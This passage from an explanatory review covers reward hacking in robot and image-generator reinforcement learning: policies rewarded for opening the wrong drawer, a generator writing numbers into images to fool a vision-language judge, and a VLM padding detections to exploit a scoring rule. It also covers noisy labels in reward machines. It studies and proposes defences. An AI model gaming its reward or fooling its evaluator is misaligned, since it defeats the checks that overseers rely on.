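Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, trained on a real robot from the start and found a different mistake. Their robot had to stack cups, and some cups in the scene were already stacked. Robometer put progress at about 0.5 before the robot had moved anything. Training with this reward lowered success from 45% to 5%, even though the reward also included a person's label of each attempt as a success or failure.

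The same reward model did not cause this problem when the robot had to lift the lid off a pot. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues also trained Robometer further on examples of failed attempts, which raised the average success rate over three tasks from 40% to between 60% and 73%, depending on where the examples came from. These figures come from 20 trials per task and reward.

### Why the usual checks passed

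Before using a reward model, a designer would normally check that it separates successes from failures. The standard measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. On the initial policy's attempts at the drawer task, Robometer scored:

| Successes compared with | Number of failures | AUROC |
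|---|---|---|
| All failures | 424 | 0.850 |
| Wrong-object failures | 72 | 0.539 |
| Other failures | 352 | 0.914 |

Robometer's overall AUROC looks good even though it hardly distinguishes successes from wrong-object failures. The overall AUROC is a weighted average, and in 83% of the failures the robot opened neither drawer far enough to count, which makes them easy to tell from successes. Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

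The robot also got better during training, which a designer would check. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Both outcomes scored far above the average, so both became more common, as the reweighting formula predicts.

RoboReward-8B also shows that a reward model can have a good average on a benchmark and still score wrong-object failures as highly as successes. In simulations, Lee and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.83) between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the robots trained with it. This helps in choosing between reward models, but it concerns success, which also rose in the drawer experiment. Under their scoring guide, a robot that handles the wrong object should get the lowest score. But on the drawer task, RoboReward-8B's scores, rescaled to 0–1, averaged 0.95 for both successes and wrong-object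 failures.

When optimization is stronger, a falling success rate can expose the problem. In a simpler version of the drawer experiment, Luo and colleagues froze the policy and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed noise sequences. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 20 such runs, which covered both of their tasks and two reward models. The second reward model, LIV, never caused a clear increase on the drawer task.

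### Changing the drawer in the instruction

Robometer could have given high scores to wrong-object failures because it misjudged which drawer had moved, or because it ignored which drawer the instruction named. To investigate, the researchers took 3,584 recorded attempts and scored the same images again with different instructions:

| Instruction | Middle drawer opened (successes) | Upper drawer opened (wrong-object failures) |
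|---|---|---|
| "open the middle drawer" | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| "open the top drawer" | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| "open the bottom drawer" | 0.761 | 0.641 |
| "pick up the cup" | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Robometer's score depends on whether the robot is opening a drawer, but hardly on which drawer the instruction names. Asking for the top drawer should have reversed the order of the first two columns, but attempts that opened the middle drawer scored even higher than before. Only the unrelated instruction made the scores collapse. RoboReward-8B also scored the middle drawer above the top one, 4.91 to 4.83, when the instruction named the top one.

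This fits how Robometer learned to compare tasks. Its training pairs combined recordings from a huge and varied dataset, so most pairs with different instructions probably also differed in the type of action or the setting. A model can distinguish opening a drawer from picking up a cup without identifying the middle drawer. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene, similar to the hard negatives in *SAM 3*'s training data.

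If a designer scored each attempt under both instructions and used the middle-drawer score minus the top-drawer score as the reward, the wrong drawer would earn more on average. In the table, this difference averages −0.07 for successes and +0.02 for wrong-object failures.

### Predicting which cube a robot will stack

To test whether their explanation did more than fit results they already had, Luo and colleagues made predictions for a second task before training. A simulated robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The decoy was either blue or nearly the same red as the target.

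The initial policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half stacking the target and half the decoy, so it mostly chose a cube by position. With the near-red decoy, swapping the two cubes barely changed how often the robot took the one in the upper position. Such a policy can stack the decoy less often by going to the other position, where it stacks the target instead. Wrong-object stacks therefore replace correct stacks rather than attempts in general.

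Robometer turned out to favour cubes from the lower position. With the near-red decoy, this mattered more than which cube the robot had stacked. The predictions followed from comparing the average scores:

| Target's position | Decoy | Score, target stacked | Score, decoy stacked | Wrong-object stacks predicted to rise? | Wrong-object stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | Near-red | 0.55 | 0.67 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
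| Lower | Near-red | 0.73 | 0.52 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Upper | Near-red or blue | 0.67 | 0.45 | No | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were right. The first two rows use the same cubes, reward model and initial policy, and differ only in which cube is where. In the lower two rows, task success also rose, to 88% and 84%. A designer who tested only one of those arrangements would have concluded that Robometer could tell the cubes apart.

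In the last row, the target is again in the position that Robometer favours less, but Robometer gave very low scores to stacks of the blue decoy. The policy learned a single position preference for both decoys, and the target's position earned more on average. This preference also eliminated the wrong-object stacks with the near-red decoy.

Comparing the decoy's score with the average over all attempts would have given the wrong answer in two of the three cases. The average was below the decoy's score in both, at 0.34 with the target in the lower position and 0.30 with the mixed decoys. Identifying the trade-offs available to the policy took some investigation, even in a scene with two cubes.

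### A check before training

The same reasoning gives a test that a designer can run on any reward before spending effort on optimization:

1. Run the initial policy on a set of test attempts.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all attempts with the reward in question.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

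The comparison in the last step is with all attempts for the drawer, since a wrong-object failure can replace any of them, and with correct stacks for the cubes.

Luo and colleagues applied the check in nine studies. It flagged the reward in five, and in each of those, training on that reward produced more wrong-object failures than training on the true outcome. In the other four, training on the reward produced no more of these failures. The researchers made seven of the nine predictions before training. The check was right in all nine studies, but they all use the same two tasks, so they provide little evidence of how well it would work in a busy kitchen.

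The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for training. Its main requirement is the labels in the second step, which a simulator can supply from the positions of the objects. On a physical robot, a person has to watch the videos, which is feasible for a few hundred attempts. The researchers did this for the 120 trials of the initial policy on the real cabinet. Robometer gave the wrong-object failures an average of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all trials. The check would therefore have flagged the reward on real images too, though only ten of the 120 trials were wrong-object failures.

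The designer also has to decide in advance which failures to look for. A check for opened drawers would not reveal that a reward favours blocking the camera with the arm. And if the initial policy never produces a certain failure, there are no examples of it to score.

### Putting the other objects back

Once the check has flagged a reward, optimizing more gently only delays the damage. In the drawer task, wrong-object failures were already rising at the first checkpoint. Using a reward that gives these failures low scores works. The researchers trained a small classifier on 384 labelled attempts to recognise success. When they used it as the reward with the second cabinet layout, success rose by 15.8 points without an increase in wrong-object failures, but the classifier has to be trained separately for each task.

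Their other repair needs no labels. After each attempt, software copies the simulator's state and returns every object the instruction does not name to its starting position. It then renders the eight images again and gives them to the same Robometer. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its original position, so the robot gets little credit for moving it.

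On the initial policy's attempts at the drawer task, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. After training with the new reward, the results were:

| Test | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer, simulated | 17.2% → 31.3% | 14.1% → 16.0% |
| Cubes, simulated, in the placement that had gone wrong | 19% → 82% | 20% → 0% |
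| Drawer, physical robot | 10.8% → 18.3% | 8.3% → 10.8% |

Rendering the images a second time without moving the objects back did not fix the problem on either simulated task. With the cubes, two of the three runs ended with a single success in 128 attempts. The improvement therefore comes from resetting the objects, not from a difference in the images.

Training with a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm, reduced the number of successes on the drawer task from 88 to 25 out of 512. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer by more than 1 mm, so the rule would have given them no reward. Resetting the objects avoids this problem because nudges don't affect the reward, but it also gives the robot no incentive to leave the other drawers alone, which would matter if one of them held something fragile.

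The re-rendering repair requires a simulator that can restore and redraw every object, and a correct list of the objects that the instruction names. With that much information, a programmer could often write a completion signal directly, and in the drawer task such a signal worked about as well as re-rendering. But with re-rendering, nobody has to define success for each new task. The method would need changes for tasks in which the robot must move something the instruction doesn't mention, such as a box in front of the cup.

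A policy trained this way can run on a real robot, as the last row of the table shows. But training on the real robot would require software to identify the unnamed objects in the camera image and edit them back into place, because the image doesn't record which pixels belong to which drawer. If the software mistook one drawer for another, it could erase the robot's success and leave the wrong drawer open in the picture.

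## What do image generators learn from a reward that counts detected objects?

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt, such as "a photo of three cups", into a picture. It is a cleaner test of detector-based rewards than a robot. The prompt names the objects and may give their number, colours or positions, so a detector or a vision-language model can check the picture against it. A person can then judge from the same picture whether the checker was right.

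Most of these generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each step as a decision in which the state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image. Only the finished image earns a reward. The generator therefore controls every pixel the checker receives, and the image doesn't record a physical scene. The intended reward is the one the rule would give for the objects a careful person sees in the image.

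### How GenEval turns detections into a score

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, built a widely used checker of this kind, with 553 prompts made from templates. No template combines a number with a position, so scoring "three cups to the left of a bowl" means joining two of its checks:

1. A detector called Mask2Former, which learned from the COCO collection of photographs, returns a label, box, mask and confidence score for each object.
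2. Software discards the less confident detections. The cut-off is normally 0.3, but it is 0.9 for counting, because the detector tends to return many doubtful boxes when a picture contains several objects of one type.
3. The software checks that there is a bowl and that exactly three cups remain.
4. It compares the centres of the boxes. A cup is "left of" the bowl only if the distance between them exceeds a minimum that depends on the size of the boxes.
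5. The picture scores 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise.

For prompts that mention colours, the software also cuts out each object, puts it on a grey background and passes it to CLIP, a network that matches images with text.

The count depends heavily on the detector's confidence cut-off. A picture of four cups passes as three if the detector's confidence in the fourth is below the cut-off, at 0.85 for example. A picture of three overlapping cups can fail because the detector may merge two of them into one box. Even so, in a test with 1,200 images, GenEval agreed with human annotators on 83% of judgements, and the annotators agreed with one another on 88%.

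### Writing the number instead of drawing it

Black and colleagues used a vision-language model, LLaVA, to describe each picture, and rewarded the generator for how closely the description matched the prompt. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number into the picture. In one example, the words "sixx ttutttas" appear above eight turtles. LLaVA treated the writing as evidence of the number. Misleading a model with text in an image is known as a typographic attack.

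This example illustrates the behavior but doesn't show how often it happened. Black and colleagues did not penalize the generator for moving away from its initial version. They inspected the saved versions by hand and picked the last one before the pictures deteriorated.

With other prompts, the same kind of reward worked well. The initial generator never drew "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would probably have failed because there would have been no reward to learn from. It learned to draw the dolphin because training covered many similar prompts at once. An exploit could presumably spread the same way, to prompts for which the initial generator never produced it.

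### Training on GenEval's own verdicts

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GenEval's detector to reward Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, replacing the all-or-nothing score with a graded one. For counting, the reward is 1 − |detected − requested| / requested, so if the prompt asks for three cups and the detector finds two or four, the reward is 0.67. For colours and positions, the generator gets part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest for the right colour or position.

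They trained the generator with and without a KL penalty for leaving its starting point. They then measured picture quality on a separate set of prompts, using networks that played no part in the reward:

| Measure | Before training | Without KL penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval score | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Image quality (DeQA) | 4.07 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.39 | 4.93 | 5.25 |
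| Human preference (ImageReward) | 0.87 | 0.44 | 1.03 |

The GenEval score did not distinguish the two trained generators, but training without the penalty reduced picture quality, which the reward did not measure.

In 2023, Black and colleagues cited research suggesting that a KL penalty may work no better than stopping training early. In this experiment the penalty did work better, because the generator reached the same score with almost no loss of quality, although training took longer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking still occurs occasionally for certain prompts.

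GenEval's software supplied both the reward and the test score, so the score of 0.95 could partly reflect pictures that the detector scores too highly. But the generator also made gains that are hard to explain that way. It was trained to draw two to four objects, yet its score for drawing five or six rose from 0.13 to 0.48. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with substantially different objects and relations, its score for two-dimensional positions rose from 0.29 to 0.54 and its score for numbers from 0.59 to 0.68. These scores are also automatic, so they are weaker evidence than human judgements would be.

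### How far the detector has drifted from human judgement

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, collected 23,226 human judgements of pictures from eight generators and compared them with GenEval's verdicts. Four of the generators show the pattern:

| Generator | GenEval score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
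| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

GenEval's scores were close to human judgement for the oldest generator but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. GenEval also ranked Qwen-Image six points above Gemini, while people put Gemini slightly ahead. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, because newer generators draw different pictures while the detector has stayed the same. In COCO photographs, the camera usually looks down on a dining table with chairs or people around it. When a newer generator drew a dining table differently, the detector labelled it a bench.

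These are net differences, so they don't give separate rates for false positives and false negatives. But for recent generators, GenEval evidently rejects more correct pictures than it accepts wrong ones. A generator trained on GenEval scores could therefore raise its score by drawing tables the way they look in COCO photographs, without becoming more accurate.

A rough calculation suggests that this explains only a small part of the Flow-GRPO result. GenEval's score for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large was 7.4 points too low. If the error was similar for the Medium version, about 7 of the 32 points it gained could have come from correct pictures that the detector had previously rejected. The other 25 would have to be real improvement or new false positives, and people would have to look at the trained generator's pictures to measure the share of each.

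*SANEval* (2026) reports a worse result for GenEval, whose scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with people's 1-to-5 ratings of 500 pictures. SANEval's own method reached a correlation of only 0.22, or 0.10 when the researchers did not round the average ratings, so the ratings themselves may be noisy.

Vision-language models have replaced detectors in many newer checkers, but they also drift from human judgment as image generators change. Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of the Qwen model as judges. With VQAScore, which scores an image using a single question about the whole prompt, each model's scores matched human judgments well for generators older than the model and less well for newer ones.

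Kamath and colleagues' method, Soft-TIFA, uses a separate question to check each object, attribute and relation, then combines the probabilities of the right answers. If these are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.63, but their geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 0.43, so one missing element lowers the score considerably. Soft-TIFA drifted less in the same test, though they expect it could still drift over a longer period.

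In *UniGenBench++* (2025), a Gemini model disagreed with the human consensus on 168 of 1,200 checks, wrongly rejecting 95 and wrongly accepting 73. Training a generator on the model's judgments would reward it for producing images that the model wrongly accepts.

### What the detector leaves out

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro with a reward from the detector Grounding DINO. The detector's score rose, while measures of human preference, aesthetics and image quality fell. The pictures became simpler, with the requested objects in the centre.

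The generator also produced malformed objects, such as duplicated limbs or a human body with a bear's head, under every reward tested, including those that don't use a detector. To see whether the rewards discouraged this, the researchers assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each with one normal and one malformed picture for the same prompt. The detector, Grounding DINO, scored the normal picture higher in 46 pairs, the malformed one higher in 13, and both equally in 143. It rarely favoured malformed objects, but in most cases its score didn't penalise them.

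Hong and colleagues then added a second reward, ArtifactReward, in which a vision-language model estimates whether a picture contains unrealistic flaws. It gave a higher reward to the normal picture in 161 pairs. The detector reward alone had raised a realism score from 0.36 to 0.41 for the smaller of two Janus-Pro models but lowered it from 0.55 to 0.52 for the larger. Adding ArtifactReward raised the scores to 0.56 and 0.63, respectively.

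An ordinary KL penalty limits what the generator learns from every picture, including those that deserve their high scores. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the penalty only to the most suspicious pictures, about 10% of each batch. It measures suspicion by taking the share of the batch that a picture beats on the main reward and subtracting the average share it beats on two other reward models. A picture that beats 95% of the batch on GenEval but only 30% and 40% on the other two gets 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60, which is high enough to be suspicious. The method also periodically moves the penalty's reference point forward so that the generator can keep improving.

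He et al. report less reward hacking without slower learning, but their two extra models predict aesthetic appeal and human preference. A beautiful picture with four cups instead of three might score well on all three measures and avoid the penalty.

The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes another safeguard, DDRL, which uses training data to keep the generator from drifting. Tests of DDRL used more than a million GPU hours and 10,000 human evaluations. Researchers also check results with judges that did not supply the reward. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) scores pictures with a second vision-language model, which also answers four yes-or-no questions about unrequested visual styles.

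### When the detector is the one in training

In *VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the network being trained is itself a perception module, a small vision-language model that learns to find named objects in photographs. The reward is mean average precision, the standard detection score, computed against existing human labels.

The official software for this score ignores any category that is absent from the photograph. If the prompt asks for cups, bowls and dogs, but the photograph contains only cups and bowls, a box wrongly labelled "dog" does not lower the score because the software leaves dogs out of the average. The model learned to list objects from every category in the prompt, often several times. In a test on COCO images with all 80 categories in the prompt, its score fell from 14.2 before training to 11.8 afterwards.

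Shen and colleagues then multiplied the reward by

min(1, number of true objects / number of predicted objects).

If a photograph contains three objects and the model lists twelve, it now keeps only a quarter of the reward. With this change, the answers stayed short and the COCO score rose to 21.1.

The fault here was in the reward rule, and a better perception module would not have helped, because the labels came from people. The repair also needs the true number of objects, which is available for labelled photographs but not for a robot's camera images. If another detector estimated that number, its errors would enter the reward again.

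### What carries over to robots

Robots can also earn a high reward while getting worse at something the reward doesn't measure, as the robots that opened the wrong drawer did. Benchmark drift matters for robots too, because a detector's error rates can change as the policy changes. A designer therefore needs to check the detector again during training.

But a robot has to create a misleading scene physically. The generator could write "sixx" by changing pixels, while a robot would need a pen or an object with the word already on it. Many pictures that would fool a detector can't be built from three cups and a tray.

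Robots also search more slowly than image generators. Black and colleagues generated 50,000 training images in about four hours. A physical robot making one attempt a minute would need 35 days of continuous work to match that number. Simulation removes much of this delay, though a simulated robot still has to move objects to change the scene. Slow search and the need to move objects don't prevent errors that are easy to trigger, such as those caused by an arm in front of the camera or a decoy cube on the block.

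These experiments cannot reproduce the problem that hidden objects pose for robots. A cup that a robot hides from the camera is still there, whereas a picture has no cup if the generator leaves it out. A single picture also cannot test whether a tracker keeps each object's identity over time. Video generators could make that test possible, and Liu and colleagues suggest using detectors and trackers as simple rewards for training them.

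## Can an agent act well when it knows its labels may be wrong?

A robot that is unsure whether it has dug up gold can dig somewhere else to improve its chances. To do this sensibly, it has to treat the perception module's output as evidence and keep track of its uncertainty. Most methods based on reward machines instead take every label as true. *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested such agents by altering, with a set probability, one randomly chosen item in the labelling function's output. Li and colleagues cite this work as showing that current algorithms are brittle when labels are noisy, and developed methods that account for the noise.

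### The formal definition of a reward machine

A reward machine has six parts, (U, u₀, F, P, δᵤ, δᵣ):

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one in which the machine starts.
- F is a set of terminal states, which end the task.
- P is a finite set of propositions.
- δᵤ is a function that takes the current machine state and the set of propositions that are true, and returns the next machine state.
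- δᵣ takes the same two inputs and returns a reward.

Li and colleagues illustrate their methods with a mining robot on a four-by-four grid. The robot must dig up at least one piece of gold and take it to a depot in the bottom left corner. P contains two propositions: "gold", which is true when the robot digs in a cell that contains gold, and "depot", which is true when the robot is at the depot. The machine has these transitions:

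| Machine state | True propositions | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gold yet | Gold | Has gold | 0 |
| No gold yet | Depot | Finished | 0 |
| Has gold | Depot | Finished | 1 |

In all other cases the machine stays in its current state and the reward is 0. As in the coffee task, the machine supplies the memory, so a robot that knows its position and the machine state needs no other memory. It looks for gold in the first state and heads for the depot in the second.

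### Why the machine's state is hidden

Li and colleagues use a grid in which the four cells in the rightmost column contain gold and two cells in the second column contain iron pyrite, or fool's gold. Pyrite is worthless, but the robot can't reliably distinguish it from gold. The perception module assigns each gold cell a 0.8 probability of containing gold, the two pyrite cells 0.6 and 0.3, and all other cells 0.

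The general setting combines an environment, a reward machine, the true labelling function L and a perception module M. The agent never has access to L. It receives M's output, which may be a list of propositions, a set of probabilities or anything else that software can compute from the agent's past observations and actions. The agent receives the true rewards only during training.

This makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent can't directly observe everything that matters for its future rewards. The mining robot knows exactly where it is, but it doesn't know the machine state, because it can't be sure that what it dug up was gold.

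Li and colleagues prove that every task in this setting is equivalent to a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, u), where s is the state of the environment and u is the state of the machine. M isn't part of this POMDP. The choice of M doesn't affect the best behaviour, because M computes its output from the agent's history, and a policy with access to that history could in principle do the same computation.

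They also prove that an agent that observes the full state gains nothing from seeing the true labels, because the labels depend only on things it already observes. If part of the environment is hidden, true labels can help a great deal. In their example, the environment is in one of two states, with equal probability, and stays there. The agent's observation is the same in both states, and it earns a reward of 1 at each step if its action matches the state. Without labels, it can only guess, which earns 0.5 per step on average. With labels, it would know the state after one step and could earn 1 at every step from then on.

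### Three ways to estimate the machine's state

All three of Li and colleagues' methods first estimate the machine's state and then give that estimate to the policy as an extra input.

The simplest method, called Naive, picks the most likely labels and treats them as facts. If M gives a cell a probability of at least 0.5 of being gold, digging there moves the estimated machine state to "has gold". This gives the right result for the four gold cells and the pyrite cell rated 0.3, but after digging at the pyrite cell rated 0.6, the robot wrongly concludes that it has gold. The mistake then persists, as it does when a single false positive advances a reward machine.

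Independent Belief Updating keeps a probability for each machine state, called a belief. If b is the current belief that the robot has gold and p is the probability that the latest dig produced some, the new belief is

b + (1 − b)p.

The first dig at the 0.3 cell raises the belief from 0 to 0.3. A second dig in the same place raises it to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, and after k digs it is 1 − 0.7ᵏ. The formula would be right if every dig were a separate gamble. But the cell either contains gold or doesn't, so the digs all succeed or all fail, and the probability should stay at 0.3. Digging in different cells does improve the odds:

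| Number of digs | Same 0.3 cell, by the formula | Same 0.3 cell, correct belief | Different 0.8 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.998 |

The underlying mistake is to treat correlated errors as independent.

In a small grid, the software can easily fix this by counting only the first dig in each cell. The fix is harder with camera images because they never repeat exactly, so nobody can list in advance which ones share an error. Li and colleagues' third method, Temporal Dependency Modelling, therefore trains a network with a memory to predict the machine's state directly from the whole history. The network learns from recorded histories labelled with the true machine state at each step. If repeated digging in one place never helped in the recordings, the network can learn to ignore the repeats.

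Li and colleagues also compare the methods when each has the best possible M. They call a method consistent if, with that M, it always computes the exact probability of each machine state given the agent's history. All three methods are consistent when the agent observes the full state of the environment, but only Temporal Dependency Modelling is consistent when part of the state is hidden. Naive can't represent a belief of one half, and Independent Belief Updating can't withdraw a belief. Suppose the robot has a 50% belief that it is carrying gold and then receives proof that it never found any. Independent Belief Updating can't move the belief back, because the machine has no transition from "has gold" to "no gold yet".

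### Tests with traffic lights, chores and coloured pillars

Besides the mining task, Li and colleagues used three simulated environments in which important propositions are uncertain:

- In Traffic Light, an agent drives along a road to collect a package and then returns home. It earns 1 for each stage and, if it ran a red light, a penalty when it gets home. Its only camera faces forwards, so it can't see the light when it reverses through the intersection.
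- In Kitchen, a cleaning robot starts in the foyer of a house. It earns 1 for leaving once the dishes, the stove and the trash are all taken care of. Each chore needs doing with a probability of two thirds, and the robot can't see which ones do until it enters the kitchen.
- In Colour Matching, a robot car receives the name of one of 18 colours. It must touch the pillar of that colour and then enter a portal, and it loses 0.2 for touching a wrong pillar.

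To train the perception modules for these environments, the researchers recorded 2,000 episodes of random behaviour in each and labelled them with the true propositions and machine states. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, they kept training the modules on data from the learning agent, to show that the difficulty remains even with almost unlimited data. They compared the three methods with an "oracle" agent with access to the true labels and an agent with a memory but no information about the reward machine. They ran each combination eight times.

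The agent with only a memory made little progress in any environment. Temporal Dependency Modelling learned about as quickly as the oracle and performed about as well in all of them. The other two methods succeeded in some environments and failed in others:

| Environment | Naive | Independent Belief Updating | Temporal Dependency Modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Takes pyrite to the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several cells first |
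| Traffic Light | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and does the chores | Stays outside the kitchen | Enters and does the chores |
| Colour Matching | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The reversing agent takes advantage of the 50% rule. The light is red less than half the time, so when the agent can't see it, Naive always estimates that the agent has not run a red light. The agent still receives the true penalty, but only at the end of the trip, and the policy can't predict it from the estimated machine state. Independent Belief Updating assigns some probability to a violation, which is enough for the agent to learn to wait for green.

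In Kitchen the same method fails badly. At every step outside the kitchen, the perception module gives each chore a one-third probability of being done. The updating rule treats each step as a new chance that the chore is done, so after t steps the estimated probability is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. After ten steps this is 98% for each chore and about 95% for all three, although the true probability that nothing needs doing is (1/3)³, or about 4%. The robot wanders outside and never goes in. Naive is also wrong here, because it assumes that no chore is done, but this error leads the robot into the kitchen, where it can see which chores are done.

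In Colour Matching, the methods had most trouble when the car hovered at the distance where it starts to count as touching a pillar, and the agents learned to avoid this by driving closer. Li and colleagues also tested the methods on recordings of random driving, where only Temporal Dependency Modelling gave accurate estimates. A policy can therefore learn to avoid situations where its perception is unreliable, provided that the true reward favours doing so.

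*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of this work, found the opposite when it varied the size of the errors in the mining task. The 50% rule worked well until an error was large enough to put a cell on the wrong side of the threshold, and then it failed. Independent updating did poorly overall, usually because the robot dug repeatedly in one square. The version that counted each square once was much more robust. The paper concluded that simple methods tend to "exploit errors in their own model".

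Repeated digging never earned extra reward, so it differs from reward exploitation. A likely cause is how these policies estimate future reward. In the 2024 mining experiment, the estimate was an average over machine states weighted by belief, so a higher belief in "has gold" could raise it even when the robot had none. The gold never moves, so the true rewards could in principle have taught the robot which cells are worthless, but this simplified formula made it harder to learn exceptions for particular cells.

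Temporal Dependency Modelling needs new training data for every new task, because its network predicts the states of one particular reward machine. Some transitions may be too rare to learn. The other two methods need only a model that evaluates individual propositions, and a general-purpose model may be good enough. Li and colleagues showed pictures of the Traffic Light environment to GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, and asked about the colour of the agent's cell. Without special training, GPT-4o was nearly as useful as the classifier they had trained for the purpose. A better general-purpose model would still not solve the problem of correlated errors.

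### Learning the reward machine from noisy labels

Li and colleagues assume that someone has already written the reward machine. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, a method that also learns the machine. Parać and colleagues published an extended version in October 2026. The agent knows which propositions exist, but not which ones matter or in what order, and has to work this out from episodes that succeeded, failed or ended without a result.

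The method begins by using Bayes' rule to convert each sensor reading into a probability. For the coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time, this gives the 0.65 calculated earlier after a signal, and about 0.0002 after no signal. The office occupies only one of the 108 cells, so with an equally accurate sensor, the probability that a signal for it is correct is just

(0.99 × 1/108) / (0.99 × 1/108 + 0.01 × 107/108) ≈ 0.48.

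The 50% rule would never register a visit to the office, and the task could never end successfully.

Prob-IRM then repeats the following steps:

1. The agent acts, and the software records the probability of every proposition at each step.
2. The software turns each recording into ten definite versions by random draws. A coffee signal with a probability of 0.65 becomes "coffee" in about six or seven of them.
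3. A program called ILASP, which learns logical rules from examples, searches for a reward machine that fits these versions. Each candidate's score is the length of its rules plus a penalty for every example it fails to explain, and the lowest score wins.
4. The agent trains with the new machine, using Independent Belief Updating to estimate the machine's state.
5. After each episode, the software compares the agent's final belief with the known outcome. If the average mismatch becomes too large, it learns a new machine and restarts the policy from scratch.

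The penalties let ILASP leave a few odd examples unexplained. A method that had to explain every example would add rules to account for sensor errors. Frequent examples carry larger penalties, so ILASP is more likely to leave a sequence unexplained if it appeared once than if it appeared many times.

The last step requires each episode's outcome to be certain. Otherwise, Prob-IRM couldn't sort the examples into successes and failures, or detect that its current machine was wrong.

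Another approach is to improve the labels themselves. In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022), the agent refines its estimate of the labelling function while it learns the reward machine. Some errors don't matter. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to bring either coffee or water to the office, so a sensor that reports coffee where there is water leaves every reward unchanged. According to Parać and colleagues, refining the labels this way requires that each location always has the same label, so it can't be used when the layout changes between episodes.

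### How well Prob-IRM works

Parac and colleagues tested the extended method on three tasks in office grids and three in WaterWorld, where the agent steers a ball among twelve moving coloured balls and must touch certain colours in order. They compared it with an agent that had a handwritten machine, a learner called ISA that treats all labels as correct, and an agent that had a memory but no machine. In the main tests, only the sensor for the first event in each task was noisy, or the sensors for the first two events if their order didn't matter. They set the probability that a signal is correct, called "confidence", to 100%, 90% or 80%.

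| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA with noise | Memory only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | Solves it at all levels | Much worse than without noise | Unreliable |
| Coffee and mail, then office | Solves it at all levels | Much worse than without noise | Fails |
| Visit A, B, C and D in order | Solves it at 100% and 90%, worse at 80% | Fails | Fails |
| Touch red, green, blue | Solves it at all levels | Much worse than without noise | Learns slowly |
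| Touch red before green, and blue at any time | Solves it at all levels | Worse than without noise | Learns slowly |
| Touch red, green, blue, cyan | Solves it at all levels | Fails, even without noise | Fails |

Prob-IRM usually ended up performing close to the agent with the handwritten machine, though it took longer in the office tasks because it had to learn a machine first. ISA's failure on the last task is little evidence of how noise affects it. Parac and colleagues attribute the failure to their own training setup, which gave ISA so many examples at once that it ran out of time.

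The noise levels are less severe than they sound. In a grid where 2 of the 108 cells have coffee, the sensor must be right on about 99.5% of all readings for 80% of its coffee signals to be correct. If it were right on only 80% of readings, just 7% of its coffee signals would be correct. These results therefore show that Prob-IRM copes when one signal in five is false, which still requires a far more accurate sensor than one that errs on one reading in five.

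Further tests changed one condition at a time. When all the relevant sensors in the coffee task were noisy, Prob-IRM did better than the agent with the handwritten machine. At every step there was a small probability that the robot had falsely registered both coffee and office. With the handwritten machine, these probabilities added up to a growing belief that the episode was over, and the software ended the episode once that belief reached one half. This belief grew more slowly with the learned machine. In the 2024 version, which stored its value estimates in tables, training with all sensors noisy became impractically slow when fewer than about 75% of signals were correct.

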